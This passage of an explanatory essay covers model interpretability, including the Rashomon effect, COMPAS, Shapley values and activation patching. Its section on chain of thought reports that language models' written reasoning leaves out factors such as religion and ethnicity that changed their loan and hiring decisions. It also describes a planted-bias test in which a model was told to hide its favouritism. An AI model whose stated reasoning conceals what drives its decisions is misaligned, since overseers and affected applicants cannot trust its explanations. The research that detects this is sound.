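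These figures show that the networks process images differently, but not which features each one uses. An experiment with the language model BERT comes closer to showing this. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies from scratch, then adapted each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting models performed almost equally well. The researchers then checked whether each model treated "a doctor" as more similar to "a man" or to "a woman", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between a model's answers and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Chance events during training had affected how strongly a model associated jobs with gender, and the ordinary test did not reveal it.

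The comparison was less clear for a network that classifies skin conditions, because the differences between copies on most skin types could have been sampling noise. Even 50 or 100 trained copies cover only a small part of the Rashomon set, so similar results across them do not prove that the data determine the rule.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) later asked whether a very accurate model has learned the mechanism that generated its data. They chose planetary motion because its mechanism is known. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shape of their orbits. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits by a force proportional to the product of the masses of the planet and the sun, divided by the square of the distance between them. His laws also apply to problems beyond orbits.

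The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position in new solar systems. Its squared error when predicting one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming each planet stays where it is.

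They then trained the network further to predict the force on a planet. When they gave it 1% of the true forces for the planets of our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also adapted it to thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions implied. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas. One of them, *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), does not contain the distance.

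A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so the network could not have computed the full force from the positions alone. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by supplying two true force values from each test system, leaving only the distance to account for. As a control, they gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities. The symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from that method's predictions in all five samples, so the task was feasible for a model that used the right quantities.

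The experiment doesn't identify the rule that the network used instead. Vafa and colleagues also studied networks trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and found a clue to what such a rule might look like. These networks almost always proposed legal moves. When the researchers adapted one to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right set of legal moves, because it had retained enough about the board for the task it was trained on.

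*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) calls the orbit result the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. However, *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the failure to the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own code. At the start of training, the codes for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for distant ones. The network never learned a precise map of space, so it could not reliably calculate distances or forces.

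Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not accumulate. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. To see what it had learned, they tested how well a linear formula could recover various physical quantities from its internal values, as measured by *R*², where 1 means perfect recovery.

| Past positions available | Recovery of the force (*R*²) | Recovery of the ellipse's shape (*R*²) |
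|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With two positions the network resembled Newton's method, and with 100 it resembled Kepler's, which fits an ellipse and continues along it. The Kepler-like network predicted better, so a developer who chose between the two by accuracy would have picked the one with the less precise representation of the force.

This reply shows that a transformer can represent Newtonian forces, though under easier conditions than those of the original experiment. It does not prove that the transformer uses those forces, because a quantity can be recovered from a network's internal values even if the network does not use it. Liu and colleagues also had to know which quantities to look for, and people who train crime models have no equivalent of Newton's law to check them against.

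### COMPAS and a rule with two features

COMPAS, the proprietary risk score that American courts use, draws on a 137-item questionnaire. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, defendants answer questions about whether their parents ever went to jail and how many of their friends take illegal drugs. In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) tested whether all this information made the score more accurate than much simpler methods.

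Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, giving the defendant's sex, age, current charge and earlier offences. The participants correctly predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years 62% of the time, compared with 65% for the risk-assessment software COMPAS. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right about 52% of the time. Dressel and Farid also reported that a linear model with two features, age and the number of prior convictions, was nearly equivalent to COMPAS, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

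Equivant, the company that owns COMPAS, took the similar accuracy as confirmation that the tool predicts well. It also objected that only a small part of the questionnaire counts towards the risk score. This objection has some merit. According to the published documentation, the score for general reoffending combines two ages with three subscales that together draw on 26 items. Comparing two features with 137 therefore exaggerates how much information COMPAS wastes.

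*The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment and got almost the same result, with people right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. But the participants were told after each answer whether they were right, which judges rarely are. In a dataset where only 11% of defendants were rearrested for a violent crime, COMPAS was right 89% of the time, and people without feedback 60%. Predicting that nobody would be rearrested for a violent crime would also have been right 89% of the time.

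The ranking of defendants was more informative. In one dataset with more detailed descriptions, the half that people ranked riskiest included 58% of those who later returned to prison, compared with 74% for an existing risk tool and 80% for the researchers' own statistical model. Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested the new results. Two models can be nearly equal by one measure of accuracy and clearly different by another, so whether they belong to the same Rashomon set depends on the measure.

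Even on Dressel and Farid's measure, similar accuracy does not show that COMPAS depends mainly on age and convictions. Two yes-or-no predictors that are each right 65% of the time may agree about every defendant, or they may be wrong about entirely different people and so disagree about 70% of defendants. The two-feature model shows that a simple rule can match the accuracy of COMPAS, but it does not explain why COMPAS gave a particular defendant a high score.

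### Models simple enough to read

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, tried to establish what COMPAS depends on. The COMPAS documentation describes a linear formula in which each additional year of age lowers the underlying score by a fixed amount. If that were true, the lowest score at each age should lie on a straight line. Rudin and colleagues plotted the scores from Broward County and found that the lowest scores formed a curve instead.

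The news organisation ProPublica assumed a particular form for the effect of age when it concluded that COMPAS gave black defendants higher scores than comparable white ones. Rudin and colleagues subtracted their own estimate of the age effect and found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history. They could not verify their reconstruction, because they lacked many of the questionnaire answers and the formula is secret. Publishing the formula would let anyone check both analyses.

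Rudin and colleagues propose replacing scores like COMPAS with models that people can read. They cite several studies in which simple rules based on age and past crimes predicted reoffending as accurately as complex models. A judge could memorise some of these rules and apply them without a calculator. A short rule also makes mistakes in the data easier to notice. With COMPAS, they found defendants who had long criminal records and low scores, but could not tell whether these were errors.

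In a 2019 article, Rudin argued against keeping a black box and adding a separate explanation. An explanation that matched the model in every case would be an equivalent model, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong about some cases, and the user may not know which. She also argued that when a large set of different models predict about equally well, which is known as the Rashomon effect, the set is likely to include a simple one.

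One objection is that companies may invest less in risk scores if they have to publish them. Rudin and colleagues reply that academics have always been willing to work on such models for important public uses, so courts don't need to pay for secret ones. This reply is persuasive for predicting reoffending, where short rules already do well, but it has little bearing on fields where good models are expensive to build.

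A more serious objection is that simple rules may not be accurate enough for other kinds of data. The COMPAS evidence concerns tables of facts that a judge already understands, such as age and convictions. A chest X-ray consists of a huge number of pixel brightness values, and no short rule about individual pixels will detect pneumonia. The crime model's data fall in between, since a grocery record can be reduced to a few totals but a year of sleep readings is harder to summarise. Developers can only find out how much accuracy a simple model loses by building a good one and comparing it with the complex model.

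Models whose weights anyone can read are also subject to underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants are so highly correlated that one can replace another, and each model used a different, largely arbitrary selection. The models were about equally accurate on new British participants, but their accuracy varied much more on participants from other backgrounds, and accuracy in the first group barely predicted accuracy in the second.

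A readable model shows what causes its own decisions. Suppose a court gives two points to anyone under 25 and one point for each earlier conviction, and treats four points or more as high risk. A 23-year-old with three convictions has five points. Removing two convictions from his record would leave him with three, so those convictions are a cause of the decision, and he can check this himself. The rule does not show whether the convictions make him more likely to offend. They might, by preventing him from getting a job, or they might only indicate circumstances that had already led him to offend. The court would use the same rule in both cases, but clearing his record would reduce his risk of offending only in the first.

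## Changing the inputs to see what a decision depends on

An analyst can test what a model's decision depends on by changing the inputs, without seeing the model's code or parameters. For example, to find out whether diet affects a person's score, the analyst can give the model two copies of that person's record that differ only in diet. If the scores differ, diet is a cause of the decision about that person. This test works even on a secret model, as long as its owner lets outsiders submit cases.

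These paired tests can distinguish models that accuracy cannot, such as the four linear models that divided their weight differently between diet and income.

Comparing one pair of inputs shows only how one change affects one person's score. Diet might affect the scores of young people but not older people, or it might matter only below some threshold, so analysts repeat the test on many records.

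### Edits that change more than one thing

A feature of a text is usually harder to change on its own than a number in a table. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit résumés to test whether longer ones do better. The model added responsibilities and achievements to make the longer versions and removed them to make the shorter ones. An employer who preferred the longer version might therefore have preferred the better-qualified applicant.

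Other edits also changed more than the trait being tested. To test the prestige of a school, the language model gave one applicant a bachelor's degree from Harvard and the other a lower degree from a community college. To make an applicant seem older, it added jobs from twenty years ago, which also made the applicant more experienced.

Arcuschin and colleagues used a second language model to look for such problems. It rated a sample of the edits for each factor, and the researchers dropped any factor for which fewer than 75% of the sampled pairs were clean, which eliminated 235 of 556 factors. One researcher also rated 75 pairs by hand. These ratings were within one point of the model's on a five-point scale 80% of the time, so some faulty edits probably passed.

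An edit that changes only the intended input can still produce an unrealistic person. If diet always matches income in the records, changing only a poor person's diet creates someone with a low income and a rich person's diet. The training data included no such people, so the model's scores for them can be almost anything. The result is still true of the model, but it may not reveal much about how the model treats the people it actually scores. One edited loan application in the experiment combined the name "Miguel Garcia", which suggested a Hispanic background, with a Hindu affiliation. That combination is only rare, but others are impossible, such as sleeping for eight hours while spending six in bed.

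An analyst can reduce this problem by using only values that occur among people with similar records, but when two features always agree, those records contain no different value to substitute.

### Seven language models and three decisions

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven language models released in 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and QwQ-32B. The models had to decide whether to interview a job applicant (1,336 résumés), approve a loan (2,500 synthetic applications) or admit a student to university (1,500 synthetic applications).

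Auditors usually decide in advance which factors to test, such as race or gender. In this experiment, a language model read 30 inputs from each task and proposed factors that might influence a biased person. It did not see the decisions. Another language model then wrote two versions of each application, one that emphasised a proposed factor and one that removed or reversed it. The seven models decided on both versions and wrote out their reasoning.

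Only pairs in which the decision changes provide evidence of an effect. If a factor has no effect, the decision should flip about equally often in each direction. McNemar's test measures how surprising an imbalance would be. With *b* flips in one direction and *c* in the other, the statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*).

Suppose the decision flips in 100 of 1,000 pairs. A split of 65 to 35 gives a statistic of 9, and chance would produce an imbalance at least that large about 0.3% of the time. A split of 75 to 25 gives 25, which chance would produce less than once in a million tests. Arcuschin and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which with 90 factors lowers the threshold to about 0.06%, so only the split of 75 to 25 would pass.

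The test relies on the imbalance because a language model's output is partly random. A model might approve an application on one run and reject it on the next, so a single flipped decision is little evidence that the changed input mattered.

The researchers looked for factors that changed a model's decisions without appearing in its reasoning. They counted a factor as unmentioned if the model cited it as a justification in no more than 30% of the pairs in which the decision flipped. Merely repeating a fact from the application did not count as citing it.

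Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application associated the applicant with a minority religion instead of a majority one. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that flipped between versions. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one version and acceptable in the other.

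The same model approved loans 6.0 points more often for applicants from ethnic minorities. In one pair of applications, a 55-year-old janitor reported an income of $156,564. The model flagged this income as suspiciously high for a janitor and a possible sign of fraud when the application described him as Caucasian, but rated it as strong and approved the loan when the application described him as African American.

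The researchers found 52 unmentioned effects across all the tasks and models, averaging 3.4 points. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the race and ethnicity effects favoured minorities. The researchers suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for discrimination, but say they have no direct evidence for this.

Fluency in Spanish was a less expected factor. QwQ-32B chose to interview applicants 4.0 percentage points more often when their résumés mentioned it, although the job did not require it, and cited it in 11.8% of the flipped decisions. This effect is hard to interpret because fluency in Spanish is a skill but may also suggest an ethnic background. In at least one pair, the edit also added experience translating documents.

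The researchers tried to separate these explanations by testing Spanish, French, German and Mandarin on 200 résumés with four other models. Spanish raised the interview rate by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French raised it by at most 2.0 and German by at most 1.0. This pattern would fit an ethnic or cultural explanation, but Mandarin had a large effect in only one of the four models. None of these results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the researchers did not test QwQ-32B.

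Only 35 of the 52 effects (67%) have a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, but this figure probably understates the strength of the evidence. The researchers calculated the intervals with the Agresti–Caffo method, which is meant for two unrelated groups of cases. Here each application appears in both versions, so the intervals are probably too wide. The interval for religion, for example, runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points, although the p-value is below one in a million.

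The sizes of the effects are less certain than their existence. Arcuschin and colleagues treat them as lower bounds, because a strict threshold hides weak effects. But the threshold also favours effects that chance has exaggerated. When the researchers generated new edits for one model three times, the effect of Spanish was 2.6, 1.4 and 0.7 points. The direction of the effect stayed the same for all nine factors they checked this way.

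They also tested whether the procedure could find biases they had planted. They told one model to secretly favour certain applicants and to base its written reasoning only on finances. The procedure detected 34 of the 40 biases and got the direction right each time.

### Whether written reasoning reveals the cause

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If this text reliably showed what caused a decision, an auditor could read it instead of running paired tests.

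A model's explanation of its decisions can omit a cause almost entirely. The reported effect of ethnicity on Claude Sonnet 4 implies about 150 flipped decisions in 1,490 pairs of loan applications, roughly 120 in favour of minority applicants and 30 against. If chance produced about 30 flips in each direction, ethnicity accounts for the other 90. The model cited ethnicity in only two or three of the flipped decisions (1.7%).

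Most factors that changed decisions did appear in the reasoning. On the loan task, 99 factors had a significant effect on QwQ-32B's decisions, and the researchers excluded 96 of them because the model cited them too often. Models can also cite a factor often in one task and rarely in another. Good English raised the interview rate by 21.5 points for one model, which cited it in 79% of its responses. In loan decisions, Gemma 3 12B favoured applicants with good English by 3.5 points and cited it in 1.0% of the flipped decisions. An auditor who checked only the hiring decisions might conclude that language models disclose this factor.

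A model can also mention a factor in its reasoning without that factor affecting its decision. Grok 4.1 Fast discussed race in 67.5% of its responses to a set of university applications, compared with 6.0% for GPT-4.1. On loan applications, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and added that it was irrelevant. The procedure does not test factors that a model regularly cites, so these figures do not show whether race affected Grok's admissions decisions.

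One counter-argument, from Emmons and colleagues (2025) as cited by Arcuschin and colleagues, is that when a task is too complex for a model to solve without writing out the steps, those steps are a necessary part of the decision. If so, monitoring the text is a reasonable way to monitor the model on such tasks. But a loan decision does not require many steps. A model can judge whether a debt is too large without writing anything down, so its explanation may play no part in the judgement.

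This is a good reason not to generalise from loans to mathematical proofs. However, Arcuschin and colleagues point out that reasoning can be necessary for an answer without containing everything that influenced it. A model might have to write out a complicated repayment schedule to calculate what an applicant would owe each month, and the applicant's religion might still affect whether it classifies that amount as affordable. Both the schedule and the applicant's religion would then be causes of the decision.

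Training a model to reason at length did not make it noticeably more open about what influenced its decisions in this experiment. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with a conventionally trained model built on the same base. On the loan task, each model was influenced by three factors it did not mention, and both cited about 97% of the factors that affected their decisions. By contrast, Chua and Evans had earlier found that reasoning models acknowledged artificial hints, such as a professor's suggested answer, 59% of the time, compared with 7% for other models. A model may find it easier to report a hint in a prompt than a preference it acquired in training.

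### Dividing a score among the features

Changing one feature at a time can miss a cause. Suppose a model gives a score of 1 to anyone who eats badly or sleeps badly and 0 to everyone else. If a man does both, improving only his diet or only his sleep leaves his score at 1. Two paired tests would suggest that neither feature matters.

Shapley values solve this problem by considering every combination of features. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the players in a game. In machine learning, they are a form of attribution, which assigns each feature a number for its share in one output of the model. For a model with *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

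φᵢ = Σ [*g*(*T* ∪ {*i*}) − *g*(*T*)] / [*n* · C(*n* − 1, |*T*|)],

where the sum runs over every set *T* of features that does not include *i*. The term *g*(*T*) is the model's average output when only the features in *T* keep this person's values, minus the average output for everybody. C(*n* − 1, |*T*|) is the number of sets of the same size as *T*. The formula is equivalent to adding the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in output when feature *i* joins.

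For the man who eats and sleeps badly, the comparison might be a person who eats and sleeps well and has a score of 0. Whichever feature is changed first, diet or sleep, raises the score from 0 to 1, and changing the other then adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a Shapley value of ½.

When the comparison is the whole population, the analyst has to choose how to fill in the features outside *T*. The conditional version averages over people who share the values in *T*, so if *T* includes a good diet, it fills in the incomes of people with good diets. The interventional version fills in incomes from the whole population, regardless of diet.

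This choice matters most when features are closely related. Suppose again that diet and income always have the same value and that the model is 0.14 − 0.10 × income, so it does not use diet. A person one unit above average on both features scores 0.04.

| Values kept from this person's record | Average score, conditional version | Average score, interventional version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.14 |
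| Diet | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Income | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Diet and income | 0.04 | 0.04 |

In the conditional version, diet lowers the average score by 0.10 if it is added first and by nothing if it is added second, so its Shapley value is −0.05. Income also gets −0.05. The interventional version gives diet 0 and income −0.10. Diet gets a nonzero value in the conditional version because it carries information about income, even though the model never uses diet.

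The conditional version uses only combinations that occur in the records, where the four linear models give the same scores. It would therefore give −0.05 to each feature in all four models, including the one in which a better diet raises the score. The interventional values for diet are −0.10, −0.05, 0 and +0.05, which match what the models do.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used a similar example to argue for the interventional version. They pointed out that a program's inputs cause its output, however the corresponding facts in the world are related. An analyst can therefore intervene on an input without knowing whether income affects diet. The widely used software package SHAP adopted the conditional version in theory but approximated it with the interventional one, which was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argued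 that the interventional version was the right quantity, and that attempts to improve the approximation made it worse.

The interventional version runs the model on people who earn little and eat well, even if no such people exist. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a dilemma: the conditional version requires a model of how the features are related, while the interventional version relies on the model's output outside its training data. If the model's scores are erratic there, they still enter the averages.

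*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version that includes a feature's indirect effects. Suppose the model uses only sleep, and eating better helps people sleep. The interventional version gives diet a value of zero, which correctly describes the model. But eating better would still lower a person's score by improving their sleep, and causal Shapley values can reflect this. To calculate them, the analyst has to know how diet affects sleep, which can't be learned from the model.

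The versions measure different things, so a Shapley value of 0.05 is ambiguous on its own. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that every paper name the version it uses. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes giving each group a joint value instead. Diet and income together would get −0.10 under either version, but a defendant would not learn which of them the model used.

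### The same attribution for opposite models

Even a correctly calculated Shapley value may not show what would happen if a feature changed. Suppose a model's only feature is how long a person sleeps, and a quarter of the population sleeps for each of the durations below.

| Hours of sleep | Score in model A | Score in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

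The average score is 0.15 in both models. A person who sleeps seven hours scores 0.20 in both, so the Shapley value of sleep is +0.05 in each. Another hour of sleep would raise that person's score in model A and lower it in model B. The Shapley value only shows that the person's score is above average.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general result of this kind for every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the model's average output. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would have had alone. SHAP satisfies both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity to a feature along a path from a reference case to the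 person's record.

The theorem concerns using an attribution to choose between two hypotheses, such as that more sleep raises the score or that it lowers it. A good rule for choosing should have a high chance of being right whichever hypothesis is true. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that if the family of possible models is rich enough, as it is for ordinary neural networks, no rule based on these attributions can guarantee a better chance than the 50% that a coin toss gives in both cases. This is because, for any attribution, the family contains models that share it but respond to the feature in opposite ways.

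This result concerns the worst case, and the models for which a rule fails may be ones that training rarely produces. It does not show that attributions are usually misleading. But Bilodeau and colleagues report that the methods also failed on average over a collection of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. They also exempt some cases. Most attribution methods identify a linear model correctly, and the gradient, or local slope, of any model shows the effect of a sufficiently small change in its inputs.

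Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as showing that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's estimate of patient survival. This conclusion is not justified, because a model's output may change sharply when a feature changes, even if that feature's Shapley value is near zero.

They recommend deciding exactly what the question is and then running the model many times to answer it. For the person who sleeps seven hours, changing the input to eight, as in the paired test, is enough to tell model A from model B. The test requires more runs when the question involves many people or combinations of features, but its result does not depend on how the model treats people far from the case in question.

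Rerunning a model with changed inputs also requires a feature that someone can edit. Changing one pixel of an X-ray has almost no effect and explains nothing. A doctor would want to know whether fluid around the lungs affected the output, but that fluid spans thousands of pixels. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) proposes labelling images with features that people understand, then looking for patterns of statistical dependence between those labels and the model's output. In favourable cases, these patterns show whether a feature affects the output or only shares a common cause with it, but the result can also be inconclusive. The method relies on assumptions about how causes produce dependence, so a clean edit would be stronger evidence where one is possible.

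### Signals that nobody suspects

A paired test can only test a feature that somebody has thought of. People often hope that an attribution will point them to one they had not considered. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether it does by planting signals in images, in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

Researchers trained networks to estimate age from X-rays of hands, assess X-rays of knees and identify breeds of dog. In some training sets, they added a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to every image in one class. For example, they pasted the tag onto the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty.

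To confirm that a network had learned the signal, the researchers added it to images that the network had placed in other classes. If this moved more than 85% of them into the planted class, they considered the network dependent on the signal. They classed a network as normal if none of the signals moved more than 10%. They used this paired test to establish whether each network depended on a signal before checking whether other methods could detect that dependence.

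They tested three kinds of explanation. Attribution methods highlight the pixels that contribute to a decision. Concept methods measure how strongly the output depends on a concept the user defines, such as stripes. The third kind lists the training images that most influenced a decision.

Attribution and concept methods could detect a visible signal, such as the tag, if the researchers already knew what to look for and examined images that contained it. They were less effective at detecting the blurred background. Attribution methods also produced false alarms, in which normal networks appeared to depend on a signal.

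The researchers then considered an engineer who does not know about the signal and looks only at ordinary images. They compared the explanations from the dependent networks with those from the normal ones. None of the methods reliably revealed that anything was wrong. This is understandable for the attribution methods, because ordinary images contain no tag to highlight.

A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, gave similar results. The participants saw a dog classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier. The researchers warned only some of them about possible spurious signals. None of the explanations helped unwarned participants detect the problem. Only the concept method helped those who were warned, and only when the signal was visible.

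These experiments used image networks and methods available in 2022, so they do not rule out better tools, but they suggest what might happen with the crime model. An analyst who suspected that custody-cell cameras had distorted the sleep data could test for it, but one who didn't would probably see sleep in a list of important features and still not know that the cameras were responsible.

### Turning suspicions into short programs

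In *UNMASK*, published in August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava try to automate both the search for suspicious features and the test of whether a model uses them. Their system works on text classifiers. A language model reads unlabelled training examples and proposes surface patterns that should not matter to the task, such as whether a sentence contains "never". It must write each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text.

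The system runs this code on a sample of 5,000 training examples and keeps the patterns associated with a label. It corrects for the number of patterns tested and checks that each association holds in a separate part of the sample. These steps show only that a pattern would be useful to a classifier.

To test whether a classifier uses a pattern, the system has a language model rewrite examples to remove the pattern while preserving their meaning. Code checks that the pattern is gone, and a different language model checks the meaning. If either check fails, the first language model tries again. The system then measures how much the edit reduces the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern, and confirms the pattern if the reduction is statistically significant and exceeds a minimum size.

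Ravuru and Srivastava tested the system on two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, because earlier research had already identified some of their shortcuts. The models had to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The system found ten patterns, including negative words suggesting a contradiction and shared words suggesting that one sentence implies the other. It confirmed nine of the ten for BERT and six for RoBERTa.

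The patterns it rejected show why the last step is necessary. One paired "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. This pattern multiplied the odds of a contradiction by about ten, but removing it had no significant effect on either model. An analyst who looked only at the training data would have expected both models to rely on it.

The system also found ten patterns in each of two collections of film reviews, where the task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones. It had enough examples to test 13 of them and confirmed none. Ravuru and Srivastava regard this as correct, because words that express approval are what the task is about. But the edits had to preserve the meaning of each review, so removing "wonderful" would usually mean replacing it with another word of praise. The result therefore suggests that the classifier did not depend on the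 particular words, but not that praise had no effect on its decisions, which would be very surprising.

The quality of the edits limits what the test can establish. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. The system also removes several patterns at once when they occur together, so the measured effect may be larger than the effect of any one of them. On a collection of online comments, it confirmed ten patterns that BERT used to identify toxic language, but only nine when it removed each pattern separately.

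The patterns helped correct the models. Ravuru and Srivastava used them to divide the comments into groups, then retrained the last layer of BERT on a balanced selection. BERT's accuracy on the group it handled worst rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that earlier researchers had achieved with groups labelled by hand. The system had not seen those labels, but its patterns covered six of the eight demographic identities in the collection, missing only "male" and "female".

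This approach would suit records of groceries and sleep in some ways, because patterns such as "more than half the night on the back" and "no fresh food for three weeks" are easy to write as code, and changing a number is easier than rewriting a sentence. But the search would miss any pattern that the language model did not propose or that a short program could not express. If the crime model had combined a year of sleep readings into a quantity with no name, an analyst could look for it only by intervening on the network's internal components.

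## Tracing the computation inside the network

Changing the inputs can show that diet affects a person's score without showing how the network calculates the score from diet. An analyst who has access to the network can look for the steps in between. A neural network passes each record through layers of units, and each unit holds a number for that record, called its activation. The analyst can read every activation, replace any of them and let the calculation continue. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to turn these numbers into an algorithm that people can follow.

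### Units that mix several features

The easiest network to understand would have one unit for diet and another for sleep, but nothing in training favours this arrangement. Suppose *d* measures how badly a person eats, *s* measures how badly they sleep, and two units hold

*u*₁ = *d* + *s* and *u*₂ = *d* − *s*.

Both units respond to both features, an arrangement called a distributed representation. Later layers can still recover diet as (*u*₁ + *u*₂)/2 and sleep as (*u*₁ − *u*₂)/2, so the network can give the same scores as one with a separate unit for each feature.

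An analyst who notices that *u*₁ rises with bad diets might call it the diet unit and set it to zero to remove diet from the calculation. For a person with *d* = 2 and *s* = 1, the units hold 3 and 1. After the edit, later layers would calculate a diet value of 0.5 and a sleep value of −0.5, so the edit would leave some of the diet information in place and make the sleep information wrong.

Individual units in real networks can be just as hard to label. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) examined a classifier that infers people's professions from their biographies and could not interpret the neurons that had large effects on its output. Some networks also contain spare components that take over when another one fails, so removing a component may change the output very little, even if that component normally performs the computation.

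### Copying one value from one person to another

Activation patching tests whether a particular part of a network carries the effect of a particular difference between two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual procedure. For diet it would work as follows:

1. The analyst chooses two records that differ only in diet. The person who eats well scores 0.10 and the person who eats badly scores 0.30.
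2. The analyst runs the network on the bad diet and saves all the activations.
3. The analyst runs it again on the good diet, but overwrites one unit's activation with the saved value. The network calculates everything after that unit from the new value.
4. The analyst compares the resulting score with the original two, then repeats the test for other units.

The result is the share of the difference in score that moves with the copied value:

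share = (patched score − 0.10) / (0.30 − 0.10).

Suppose the last layer has three units and the score is 0.06 + 0.15*h*₁ + 0.05*h*₂ + 0.02*h*₃.

| Unit | Activation, good diet | Activation, bad diet | Score after copying | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |
| *h*₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 25% |
| *h*₃ | 2 | 2 | 0.10 | 0% |

The third unit might carry age. It contributes 0.04 to both scores, so setting the unit to zero would lower both and could make it look relevant to diet. Copying its value from the other person changes nothing, because the two people are the same age.

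The choice of the second input determines what the test can find. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, and copying them from an Italian version of the sentence locates those that deal with the language. If the two people in the crime example also differed in income, the analyst would find the units for both differences and could not tell them apart.

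A share of 100% can be uninformative. If the network had a single unit just before the score, copying its value would always move the whole difference, because that unit contains the results of every earlier step. This would confirm that the effect of diet passes through the unit, which the analyst already knew, but it wouldn't show where the network processed diet.

The size of a component's measured effect also depends on whether it is measured in probability or log-odds. Classifiers usually add up evidence as log-odds and convert the total into a probability at the end. A unit that adds 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.02 to about 0.05, but one of 0.50 to about 0.73. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to measure differences in logits, which for a yes-or-no outcome amount to log-odds, because a component's contribution then depends less on the rest of the calculation.

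Patching does not always single out a small part of the network. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) applied it to models that answer questions about images. The experiment corrupted an image, copied in activations from the intact version one component at a time, and measured how much of the model's lost preference for the right answer returned. The recovery was concentrated in a few components of Qwen2.5-VL-3B but spread thinly across InternVL3-2B. An analyst looking for "the diet part" of a network like InternVL3-2B might find only many tiny effects.

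### When either of two parts is enough

Changing one unit at a time can miss causes, just as changing one input at a time missed both causes when a man ate and slept badly. Suppose units A and B both switch on when somebody eats badly, and the score is 0.30 if at least one is on and 0.10 if both are off. Switching off either unit alone leaves the score at 0.30, so neither seems to matter, but switching off both lowers it to 0.10.

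Copying values in the opposite direction solves this problem but creates another. The table compares the OR rule with an AND rule, which gives 0.30 only if both units are on.

| Starting record | Copied from the other record | Score under OR | Score under AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad diet | A | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Bad diet | A and B | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Good diet | A | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Good diet | A and B | 0.30 | 0.30 |

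Starting from the bad diet (noising) tests whether A is necessary for the high score, while starting from the good diet (denoising) tests whether A is sufficient. Noising one unit at a time misses both parts of an OR, and denoising one unit at a time misses both parts of an AND. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds that a search that discards components as it goes may keep only half of a rule.

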